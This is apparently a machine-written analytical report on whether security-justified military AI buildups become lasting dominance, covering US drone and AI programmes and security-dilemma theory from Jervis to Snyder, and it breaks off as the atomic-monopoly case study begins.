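# Whether military AI buildups justified by security become lasting dominance

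## What the question means and how the cases are judged

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, either inside weapons or in software that helps commanders decide where to send them. Governments that build it up nearly always say they are protecting their soldiers, cities or allies against rivals who are building it too. Some of these buildups could give one state an advantage that its rivals cannot undo, which it could then use to control other countries. Historians and political scientists were asking how often this happens, and why, in buildups of battleships and nuclear weapons long before the question came up for AI.

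The reason for a buildup and its goal need separate treatment, as the US Drone Dominance Program shows. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is spending $1.1 billion over two years to supply combat units with more than 200,000 small, cheap one-way drones, which fly into their targets and explode. In the department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), Owen West, director of the Pentagon office that helps run the program, said the reason was that adversaries were expanding their drone forces at an alarming rate, and the United States was building new capabilities "to match these threats". The same announcement gives the goal as "an enduring edge over our adversaries". Unlike a state that wants only to match a rival, a state that wants an enduring edge cannot stop when it draws level, because each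 gain by the rival calls for another of its own.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, had made the same move a year earlier in the memo behind the programme, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). He began with adversaries who produce millions of cheap drones a year and American units that lack them, and within a page he was writing of a "technological leapfrog" and "drone dominance". The word can mean something modest. When West and Metz (2026) promised drones that could "dominate" in the toughest battlefield environments, in their prepared Senate testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, they may have meant little more than drones that keep working under jamming. It is harder to read Kingsley Wilson, the Pentagon press secretary, that way when she predicts that America will soon be "the dominant force" in making small drones, as quoted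 in Vergun's *Pentagon Press Secretary Says DOW Scaling Drone Production* (2025).

So far the programme looks like an effort to catch up. Early in June 2026, Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported 20,000 drones on order against a forecast of 30,000, with only one company having finished its deliveries, although officials put the orders at 30,000 the same month. The drone that scored highest in the first competition was a Ukrainian design. The technology is improving fast. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reported that all 11 drones in the long-distance part of the second competition reached 15 km, whereas only 24% had managed 10 km in the first, and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more. Yet in November, according to Shephard's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials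 test how fast industry can respond* (2026), six of the eight suppliers at a trial of reusable bomber drones were Ukrainian. Even the full 200,000 drones would be few compared with the millions that Hegseth attributes to adversaries every year. Officials' talk of dominance is evidence of their aims, but very weak evidence of their capabilities.

The same mixture appears in missile defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025), a fact sheet on the system now known as Golden Dome, gives the common defence of American citizens as the goal. The system's listed components include the ability to strike missiles on enemy territory before they are launched. The White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), a later order, carries the project forward. Its title is weak evidence of a wider aim, since most of the order concerns civil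 exploration, as Breaking Defense's *New Trump space policy sets 2028 deadline for moon base* (2025) noted. The pre-launch strikes matter more, because a rival has to plan for what the system could do to its missiles, whatever Washington calls it.

### What military AI consists of

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) counts AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations among the methods that warring parties now use routinely. The UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), gives a wider picture. Most of what the governments described falls into four groups.

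A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans to human commanders. An American example is the Maven Smart System, which UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* describes as an intelligence and targeting platform. Such a system gathers images and other reports, marks what looks like a vehicle or a launcher, and ranks the results for an officer, who decides what to do. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that such software filters what commanders see and so shapes their options. They attribute superiority in decisions more to control over this filtering than to better sensors or faster weapons. They provide no measurements, but their argument explains why armed forces want such systems even when a person approves every strike.

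Drones need more careful sorting, because an uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily autonomous. A soldier steers the Ukrainian design that won the first American competition all the way to its target through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 km long. Other attack drones fly themselves to coordinates that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon in the strict sense can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, but officials often use "autonomous" loosely. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it had sent its forces in the Middle East "low-cost autonomous capabilities" comprising more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 sea drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. The great majority of these items were defensive, but the count is a poor guide to the delivery's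 purpose, since a small number of strike weapons can do a lot of damage and good protection at a base makes it easier to launch them.

Cyber tools include software that detects intruders in a military network or a power grid's control system. Several governments told the United Nations that they valued AI for this, and several also feared AI-assisted attacks on the same infrastructure. Defensive and offensive skills overlap because a weakness found for repair can also be used to break in.

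The remaining group, planning and logistics software, receives the least attention. It predicts when engines will need repair, allocates supplies, runs simulations and does paperwork. One example is the Pentagon's War Data Platform, a central hub for the department's data. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports an $821 million order in July 2026 to integrate it. Such a hub can determine how quickly weapons reach the front and how long they keep working.

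In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following an executive order on terminology. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. This report uses "AI" for the existing technologies and "superhuman AI" for the hypothetical ones.

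Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, places commercial cloud services at the civilian end of the range, targeting software for drones at the military end, and adapted commercial language models in between. A state therefore cannot guard its military AI as closely as a secret alloy, because companies sell similar systems on the open market. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose effect on the military balance depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as engineering. Buying AI is therefore not enough. A military must also adopt it, which means turning it into trained units, procedures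 and supplies that function in war.

### Buildups, leads, dominance and empire

A security-justified buildup is an increase in military capability that the state explains by a threat to itself or its allies, whether that threat is real, exaggerated or invented. States can explain almost any kind of military AI this way, so the justification does not distinguish one buildup from another. Governments told the United Nations that AI could lower the risk to their soldiers, detect threats sooner and spare civilians. Several of them also feared an arms race and growing inequality between states, and some thought AI might favour attack over defence.

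A lead is a capability that one state has and its rivals do not yet have, measured in time or in quantity. A state can lead by one measure and not the other. A rival may understand a new drone within weeks but need years to make enough of them, or it may own a large stock that a single software update has made outdated.

Lasting dominance is a lead so large that rivals avoid contesting the holder by force, and that survives at least ten years of their efforts to catch up. If no rival tries to catch up, a long lead shows only that none of them wanted the capability. Rivals must also be holding back because of the lead, which is hard to establish because states often stay at peace for lack of anything to fight over. The ten-year minimum is a convention. A much shorter period would count leads that rivals had no time to answer, since adoption is slow, and a much longer one would leave hardly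 any cases to study.

A buildup is imperial if a state uses it to control the territory, politics or resources of other states, whatever reason it first gave. This can happen without an invasion. A government that gives up a policy because a stronger state threatens it has lost some control over its own politics. The line between control and ordinary influence is blurred, but the best evidence of control is a specific demand, backed by force or the threat of it, that the weaker state obeys against its own wishes. The definition also covers a state that occupies land to stop attacks launched from there. The attacks are part of the threat it faced and may justify the occupation, but the occupier still controls the land.

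The size of an advantage and how its holder uses it are separate matters. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and went on to occupy much of China and South-East Asia, and its leaders described much of this as self-protection. This imperial buildup never brought lasting dominance, since Chinese armies fought back for years and Japan's empire collapsed in 1945. A state could conceivably do the opposite, holding a submarine force or missile shield that no rival dares to test for decades while leaving its neighbours' land, governments and resources alone. Some theorists doubt that a state with such power would show such restraint. Evidence should settle whether they are right, so the definition of dominance should not already include control.

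### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to each buildup, and each case ends with a short answer to all of them:

1. What threat did the state cite, and how real was it?
2. Did the aims grow, and if so through what mechanism?
3. How large was the lead?
4. How did rivals respond, and how long did the lead last?
5. Did the state use the buildup to control others?

Judging a threat means comparing what officials said with what the rival had and could do at the time. Even a real threat may not justify the programme that officials use it to defend. West and Metz told the Senate that small attack drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. That gives an army a strong reason to learn to fight with and against these drones, but a weaker reason to seek a permanent edge in making them.

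A state's aims have grown when it adopts a goal that the original threat does not call for, such as moving from parity to permanent superiority, or from guarding a border to deciding who governs on the other side. Higher spending alone does not show this, because a state might spend more in pursuit of an aim it had all along. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request to raise the budget of one Pentagon office for autonomous warfare from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. Yeni Şafak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces* reported that the department also plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Neither plan is enough to show that US aims have grown.

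The mechanism may be fear, as in the security dilemma, where one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe and lead them to arm in turn. It may also be the domestic interests of offices and companies that profit from expansion, or success that makes larger goals look easier to reach. Annett and Giordano describe how fear can affect an organisation, with rivals' plans for AI-driven warfare pushing American forces to adopt AI faster, which leaves less patience for evaluation and debate. If they are right, a state could slide towards larger aims without anyone having chosen them.

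Who leads in AI depends on what is being compared. Bego distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. She writes that the United States and China are well ahead in the most advanced AI, while smaller countries have better chances in spreading and applying it. A military lead should be judged by comparing forces in the field, so a laboratory result or a budget request is weak evidence of one.

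Rivals can respond to a military lead by arming, finding allies or copying the technology. Sometimes they do better by making the advantage worthless. For example, armies that had invested in jamming the radio links of small drones then faced drones controlled by cable, which had no radio link to jam. This kind of response can end a lead long before the rival matches the original technology, so the question covers both how rivals respond and how long a lead lasts.

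This report judges the remaining question, about control, by what governments do. Speeches and strategy documents help to explain why a government acted, but a programme counts as an imperial buildup only if it coerces others, whether its language is boastful or mild.

### The eight cases

Two cases predate the AI period: the American atomic monopoly and the nuclear buildup that followed it, from 1945 to 1972, and the American lead in precision weapons from the 1970s onwards. In both, American governments cited the Soviet Union as the threat, the technology was new, and enough time has passed to see how rivals responded. Because the outcomes are known, these cases also test the questions themselves. Questions that cannot tell these two buildups apart will be of little use on programmes still under way.

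The AI cases cover different positions in the competition. The United States and China are the largest builders. American controls on AI chips are included because a state can also extend its lead by slowing a rival down. Israel is a small state with advanced technology that has used AI to help choose targets. Ukraine and Russia fight each other with drones and AI, so each side responds to the other within the same war. Plans for a decisive lead through superhuman AI are included, though no such force exists yet, because some of their supporters openly seek an advantage over everyone, including nuclear states.

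Eight prominent cases cannot show what percentage of security-justified buildups end in dominance, because buildups that faded early attract little study and are missing. The cases lean towards the United States, which is the builder in four of them, and much of the planning for superhuman AI is American too. They are also not independent of one another, since China has spent decades preparing for American precision weapons, and the chip controls exist largely because of China.

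All six AI cases are unfinished. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its first large AI targeting effort, in 2017, and the broad American controls on advanced chips date from 2022, so neither has run for ten years. Several cases already have evidence about threats, aims and the use of force against others, and Israel and Ukraine have a great deal. For now, anyone judging how long a lead lasts can give only the position at the end of 2026 and the direction in which it is moving.

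## Why a state that wants only safety may seek superiority

A government that sincerely wants to arm only for protection may still end up trying to become stronger than every other state. Political scientists disagree about why this happens and whether superiority makes a state safer. Some think fear is enough, because no authority above states can enforce promises between them. Others blame ambitions the state had from the start, or domestic groups that profit from expansion.

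### Fear and the Stag Hunt

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that even states content with what they have can end up in arms races and wars, because the measures that protect one state can threaten another. Britain in the early twentieth century could not protect itself without threatening others, since a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germany did build the fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could threaten German colonies and trade.

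Jervis used the Stag Hunt, a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to explain the problem. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others go hungry. For states, staying at the post means holding back from arming, and chasing the rabbit means arming. Every state likes mutual restraint best, followed by arming while the rival holds back, then an arms race, and last, staying unarmed while the rival arms.

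Jervis only ranked these outcomes, but numbers make the effect of fear easier to see. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, arming alone 3, an arms race 2, and staying unarmed while the rival arms 0. Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore arm, because arming is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. If the rival makes the same calculation, both arm and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each has also seen the other arm, so each has less reason to trust the other next time.

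The threshold rises with the harm the state would suffer if it stayed unarmed while its rival armed. If that outcome is worth 1, because the state could recover in time, restraint is worth 1 + 3p and the threshold falls to 1/2. If it is a disaster worth −2, restraint is worth 6p − 2 and the threshold rises to 4/5. If it is worth −20, the threshold is about 96%, which helps to explain why people who expect the loser of a race to superhuman AI to lose everything so often want a decisive lead.

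After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and Austria both wanted to preserve the peace settlement, but Austria's vulnerability led it to interfere in the politics of other states. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would have found out too late. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed that a great power had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, in case their mistakes disturbed everyone else.

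The argument so far explains why a frightened state arms, but such a state could stop at parity. Jervis gave several reasons why it might not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state has to allow for a friendly rival turning hostile in ten years. It may also face several rivals at once. Winston Churchill, as the minister in charge of the British navy, worried that the warships of small states might join Britain's enemies through purchase, diplomacy or threats. A fleet that could beat every such combination would have to be much larger than any one rival's. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot both be safe. For example, if each side feels safe only with the larger army, no treaty can satisfy both, however well they understand each other.

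Leaders make matters worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that saw the NATO treaty as a threat should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, a rival's alarm proves its guilt. A British army memo of 1903 shows a similar oversight. It worked out what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

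### When arming threatens others and when it does not

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper given the available weapons and the geography. If defending is easier, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival's next reply will be smaller again, and the arms race gradually ends. If attacking is easier, states need large forces in peacetime, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first.

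It also depends on distinguishability, which is whether a rival can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. Forts cannot occupy anyone else's land, so a state that relies on them gives its neighbours little to fear. If the two kinds of forces look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor has to reveal itself by buying forces meant for attack. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

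| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | States still alarm one another, but modest forces are enough, so all of them can be fairly safe. |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | States can arm without threatening others, and an aggressor's purchases give warning, but attacks may succeed. | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves and their attacks tend to fail. |

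Jervis thought that the combination of easier defence and indistinguishable forces fitted most of history. Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous case, chiefly because its leaders had seen Prussia win quick wars and expected attackers to win the next one. Trenches and machine guns instead gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, Germany and France could both have secured themselves with strong defences. After the war Britain and France made the opposite mistake, trusting defence so much that they thought no sane German leader would try to dominate the continent.

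Weapons are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon that protected its troops as they advanced. The German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. A missile shield can also support aggression, and AI software that can direct either a shield or a strike is even harder to classify.

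Even a state that wants only security (a "security seeker") may have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. The political scientist Charles Glaser lists four in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997): attack may be far cheaper than defence, the state may have promised to protect distant allies, it may need to recover land lost early in a war, and it may want to deter rivals by threatening a counterattack. Glaser broadly accepts Jervis's two variables, but he also cites James Fearon's argument that wars over long historical periods have not followed the pattern that the offence-defence balance predicts. The balance is easier to define than to measure, and leaders have often misjudged it, so it is safer to ask what rivals believed about it than to assume they knew the facts.

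### Protecting what the state already holds

A state can also expand its territory out of fear. At the start of the twentieth century, the British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so his generals found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the "gateways of India". He said the gateways were "getting further and further away from India", and he did not know how far west the generals would take them.

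In the process that annoyed Balfour, each acquisition gave Britain something more to lose and brought it closer to somebody else who might take it. Taking India gave Britain a new neighbour in Russia, which was expanding through Central Asia. It also gave Britain a sea route to protect, so it could not let a rival threaten South Africa or, later, Egypt. These places had neighbours of their own, and other European powers had interests there. British officials could give a defensive reason for every step, but together the steps gave Britain control over other people's land.

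Jervis thought the same process worked with influence as well as territory. A powerful state makes promises to more countries and takes positions on more disputes, so it needs more power to back them up. It also finds it harder to withdraw, because others see a great power's retreat as weakness, even if they would consider the same retreat ordinary for a small state. Japan began expanding into China and South-East Asia partly because it feared losing supplies in wartime. Jervis argued that a guarantee of access to those supplies could have removed that motive, but that no authority existed to give one.

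### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, used a pair of equations to describe how a race can either settle down or run away. Let x be one state's arms and y its rival's. In the symmetric case both states behave alike:

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = kx − ay + g

Reaction, k, measures how strongly a state responds to its rival's arms. Cost fatigue, a, measures how strongly the expense of its own arms holds it back. Grievance, g, is whatever would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival, including hostility and ambition. The race stops when x and y stop changing. Since the two sides are alike, x and y then both equal g/(a − k), as long as a is larger than k.

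With a = 0.3 and g = 10, a reaction k of 0.2 gives an arms level of 10/0.1, or 100. Raising k to 0.28 raises the level to 10/0.02, or 500. The two states are no more hostile than before, but a 40% stronger reaction leaves them with five times as many arms. At k = 0.3, reaction exactly cancels fatigue, and both sides add 10 in every period without limit. Above 0.3, the growth accelerates.

Two identical states never produce a lead, so one can arise only when they differ. Suppose one state's grievance doubles to 20 while its rival's stays at 10. At k = 0.2 they settle at 160 and 140. If they react more strongly to each other, at k = 0.28, they settle at about 759 and 741. The more determined state then has nearly five times as many arms as at k = 0.2, but a slightly smaller lead. A difference in cost matters more. If both grievances are 10 and k is 0.2, but the rival's fatigue is 0.6 instead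 of 0.3, the levels are about 57 and 36, a lead of 60%. If the model is any guide, determination alone gives a state a small and expensive lead over a rival that reacts strongly, and large leads depend on the rival being unable to afford a full response.

Jervis noted that Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914, when states sharply raised their arms budgets in response to one another. It describes other periods only crudely, because governments do not react at a fixed rate and the equations treat arms as a single quantity, which leaves out responses that make the other side's weapons useless. The equations also cannot separate fear from ambition, because k and g may each reflect some of both.

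### Whether superiority is safe

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states and the lack of any authority above them, have argued for decades about whether a state gains by trying to become the strongest. John Mearsheimer says that it does. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer (2006) gave five assumptions behind this view: no authority stands above states, every great power has some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, all states want to survive, and great powers calculate rationally. He concludes that it is rational for a great power to seek hegemony, or mastery over all the other states in its system. This position is known as offensive realism.

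Under these assumptions, uncertainty gives a state a reason to seek superiority. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, explains that for Mearsheimer no state can know how large a margin over its neighbours would make it safe today, or what its rivals will be able to do in ten or twenty years. A state that stops when it feels strong enough therefore takes a risk it could avoid by making any challenge impossible. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of his book in The National Interest, Mearsheimer does not claim that every state tries this all the time, since most are too weak and even strong ones have to protect what they hold while they look for more. Strong states aim for hegemony in their own region.

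The realist Kenneth Waltz started from similar ideas but reached a milder conclusion. He thought states should seek an "appropriate" amount of power, because other great powers will join forces against one that seeks too much, a response realists call balancing. Glaser, another defensive realist, argues that a buildup can leave a state in a worse relative position once its rivals respond. It may also convince them that the state is greedy, meaning that it would want more even if it were safe, and so make them more hostile than its weapons alone would. He rejects the idea that uncertainty obliges states to assume the worst about each other, because doing so leads to overly competitive policies.

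The defensive side can cite many historical failures. Jack Snyder's *Imperial Temptations* (2003) lists Napoleon's and Hitler's marches on Moscow, Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, all attempts to win security through expansion that ended in collapse. Mearsheimer replies that his theory predicts such bids, whereas Waltz has to treat them as foolish and explain them with a separate theory of foreign policy. In a *Security Studies* article, Mearsheimer adds that rational states sometimes miscalculate and end up worse off.

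This reply makes Mearsheimer's theory harder to test. He accepts that strategically foolish behaviour counts against it, but if a disastrous bid for hegemony can pass as a reasonable gamble that went wrong, it is hard to say what foolish behaviour would look like. Defensive realists also have trouble explaining the United States, which expanded across North America in the nineteenth century without provoking a coalition strong enough to stop it. Both sides agree that strong states frighten others, but they differ over how often the others manage to respond in time. The history of actual leads can help answer that question.

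### Greedy states

Randall Schweller thinks this debate leaves out the states that cause most of the trouble. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he called for theorists to bring back the revisionist state, one that wants to change the existing order for its own gain. He holds that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, because its rivals are arming against a real danger. Rynning and Ringsmose support this complaint in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, saying that modern realists tend to assume either that all states are content or that all are ambitious, and so understand change badly.

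Glaser's notes connect this point to the Stag Hunt. A greedy state can make peaceful ones behave as it does, because a security seeker that faces a greedy rival may start to value expansion as a means of protection. In the numbers used earlier, the payoff from arming alone might rise from 3 to 5, above the 4 for mutual restraint. Restraint is still worth 4p, but arming is now worth 2 + 3p, which is larger for any p. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, at least if they play only once.

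Some aggression looks more like greed or recklessness than fear. Jervis accepted that Nazi Germany risked its own survival for the chance to reshape the world. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, makes a similar point about Russia's war on Ukraine. He thinks neither offensive nor defensive realists explain the war well, because both assume that states pursue security.

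In practice it is hard to sort states into the two types. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, he seemed at first to be protecting Cuba and his own country. Later research indicated that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which makes the move offensive. But Jervis thought Khrushchev wanted that pressure mainly to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which are defensive aims. The answer changes each time we ask why he wanted something. Rivals have to judge a state's motives at the time, decades before its archives may settle the matter.

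### A curve that joins the two realisms

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi (2011) argues that offensive and defensive realists are each right about part of the curve relating a state's power to its security. He starts from Waltz's remark that excessive weakness may invite an attack and excessive strength may lead others to arm and join forces. He defines power as a state's capabilities relative to others and security as its probability of survival.

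When a state is weak, more power makes it safer. The state deters enemies and becomes a more attractive ally, and its rivals do not yet have enough reason to unite against it. At some point its allies begin to fear its growing control over them more than they fear the common enemy. Some leave, neutral states join the other side, and each further gain in power makes the state less safe. If it nevertheless keeps growing until no coalition could defeat it, the others give up and take its side, which political scientists call bandwagoning, and its security rises again. Offensive realism fits the early rise in security, defensive realism fits the peak, and the final rise corresponds roughly to lasting dominance.

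Fiammenghi puts the peak in security at about one-third of the military capabilities in the system, based on a study by Jack Levy and William Thompson of how European states reacted to strong land powers. He puts the point where resistance becomes hopeless at about 45%. In theory it would be 50%, but coalitions are hard to organise and so need a surplus of capabilities. Germany illustrates the dip in security between these two points. In 1887 its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had secured it with a web of agreements. By 1905 it was much stronger, but France, Britain and Russia were turning against it.

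On this view, a state near the peak can stop and keep its friends, as Britain did in nineteenth-century Europe, or accept years of greater danger in the hope of becoming strong enough to be safe again. Fiammenghi considers both choices rational. A state that presses on can reduce opposition by hiding its aims, appealing to shared ideals or paying others to accept its lead, as the United States did when it financed Europe's recovery after the Second World War. Paying others may not work for long, because rivals know the payments will end once the strongest state no longer needs anyone's consent.

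The curve is helpful, but its numbers are rough. Fiammenghi calls one-third a first approximation, and it comes from land powers in Europe. Levy and Thompson found that states seldom form alliances against naval powers, whose actions threaten others more than their size does. A bigger problem for the cases here is that Fiammenghi treats a rival's own arming as relatively ineffective. Nuclear weapons let a fairly weak state threaten unbearable damage in response to an attack, and Jervis pointed out that it can protect this ability for much less than an enemy would spend trying to remove it. A country with a small share of the world's military power may therefore be very hard to dominate.

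In 2011, Fiammenghi placed the United States beyond the higher threshold and China on its way to the lower one. He attributed the American position largely to the unexpected collapse of the Soviet Union. If he is right, one of the clearest cases of dominance came about mainly because a rival failed, which the United States could not have counted on.

### How groups at home sell expansion as security

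Snyder looks for causes inside the state. He argues that every major case of overexpansion has relied on "myths of empire", arguments that a state can best find security by expanding. One myth is that the attacker always has the advantage. Another is that small defeats far away will bring down everything else, like dominoes. In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, on the Upper Nile. Each believed that France could build a dam there, cause chaos in Egypt, force Britain out of the Suez Canal and cut it off from India. A third myth is that the enemy is very dangerous if left alone but will give way if hit hard. Japan's rulers thought the United States so strong and aggressive that they needed an empire to resist it, but so irresolute that one blow at Pearl Harbor would discourage it from fighting.

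Such contradictions are odd if leaders are simply weighing dangers. Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains them by domestic politics. An army, a shipbuilding industry or a colonial lobby gains a great deal from its favourite project, while the cost is spread across taxpayers who are not organised to resist. These groups back one another's projects, so their coalition adopts more of them than any one member wanted. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy got a fleet that alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs that angered Russia. Since few voters would pay for a list of private benefits, the coalition presents the whole programme as a matter of national survival. Its leaders may come to believe this, or may have persuaded the public so well that they cannot back down. Snyder expected the worst results where a few such groups share power, and better ones in democracies,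 where the people who bear the costs can vote.

Jervis allowed for something similar when he wrote that cooperation becomes especially hard if a military-industrial complex gives a state reasons to value arms for their own sake. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a different Snyder, Glenn Snyder (2002), praised Mearsheimer's theory as a major advance but also criticised it for neglecting domestic politics and institutions.

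Mearsheimer objects that domestic explanations make defensive realism almost impossible to disprove, because its proponents credit the international system when a state behaves as their theory predicts and blame the state's politics when it does not. Fiammenghi adds that a state that keeps expanding may be rationally trying to get past the dangerous part of the curve, so it need not have drawn the wrong lessons from history or been swayed by lobbies.

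The record of democracies is also mixed. Britain and France were both democracies at the time of Fashoda, and the United States fought in Vietnam on the domino theory. Snyder argues that democracies correct themselves sooner, which is more believable than a claim that they are immune to overexpansion. Britain settled its quarrels with France and Russia at the start of the twentieth century to concentrate on Germany, and the United States withdrew from Vietnam and adopted a more patient strategy. However, Snyder studied empires that overreached. Similar coalitions may have backed expansions that succeeded, and their arguments would not look like myths because the promised benefits arrived.

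The best evidence for his account would come from timing and from who gains. If officials describe a growing threat as the budget grows, while the rival's forces stay the same, domestic interests are a likely cause. Fear explains more if their descriptions closely follow changes in the rival's forces.

### What each position predicts for the cases

| Position | When a state's aims should grow | What should happen to a lead |
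|---|---|---|
| Jervis | When attack looks easier than defence and rivals cannot judge the purpose of its forces | Rivals arm out of fear; the race eases once both sides feel able to protect themselves |
| Mearsheimer | Whenever a great power has a good chance of gaining more | The leader keeps pressing, and rivals keep trying to catch up |
| Waltz and Glaser | When leaders misread their own interests | Balancing wears it away, often leaving the leader less safe |
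| Schweller | When the state was greedy before the buildup | A greedy state uses it for gain; a contented one holds what it has |
| Fiammenghi | While the state is weak, or if it thinks it can get beyond resistance | Opposition grows past about one-third of capabilities and stops near 45% |
| Snyder | When groups that profit from expansion hold power with little check from those who pay | Expansion creates new enemies until the costs force a retreat |

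Almost everyone in the table would expect the Soviet Union to respond to the American atomic monopoly, so the Soviet response does little to show whose theory is right. They disagree more about what the United States would do with its advantage while it lasted. Mearsheimer would expect it to try to stay ahead even after both countries could destroy each other. Jervis would expect the race to slow at that point, provided each side trusted its ability to strike back.

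The American buildup of precision weapons is a better test of the curve because the Soviet Union, the main rival, collapsed halfway through it. Fiammenghi's argument implies that other states would accept the American lead at first and begin to resist as it shrank. Waltz's theory predicts that balances form again after a power becomes dominant, so a long delay would be surprising.

Mearsheimer would expect a rich and powerful China to try to dominate Asia whatever its leaders say now, while Jervis would look for signs that its buildup was a response to American forces. American controls on AI chips resemble the case in Richardson's equations where arms cost one side more than the other. The controls could therefore produce a larger lead than extra American spending would, but only if China cannot replace the chips. Waltz would expect China to try very hard to replace them.

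Israel and Ukraine are too small to seek hegemony over a whole region of great powers, so their vulnerability matters most. Jervis's comparison of Austria and Britain suggests that a state that could not survive a mistake will try to control threats beyond its borders, even if it wants no more land. In Russia's case, Schweller and Rendall would point to what its government wanted before the war. Supporters of a decisive lead through superhuman AI hope, in effect, to cross the dangerous part of Fiammenghi's curve before rivals can combine. Whether that is possible depends on how soon the rivals notice and what they can still do.

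The positions differ most clearly when a threat recedes. A state that armed out of fear alone should then cut its forces or at least stop enlarging its aims. Mearsheimer would expect the state to use the opportunity to get further ahead, and Snyder would expect the groups that profit from the programme to find another danger to justify it. The United States faced this situation when the Cold War ended.

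## The American atomic monopoly and nuclear buildup, 1945 to 1972

The United States started the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help, because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein had written to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. The German effort never got far, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. The project went on, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. It ended the war as the only country that could make them. American officials then turned their attention to the Soviet Union, the one rival that seemed to have both the motive and the resources to catch up.

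### How long the monopoly would last

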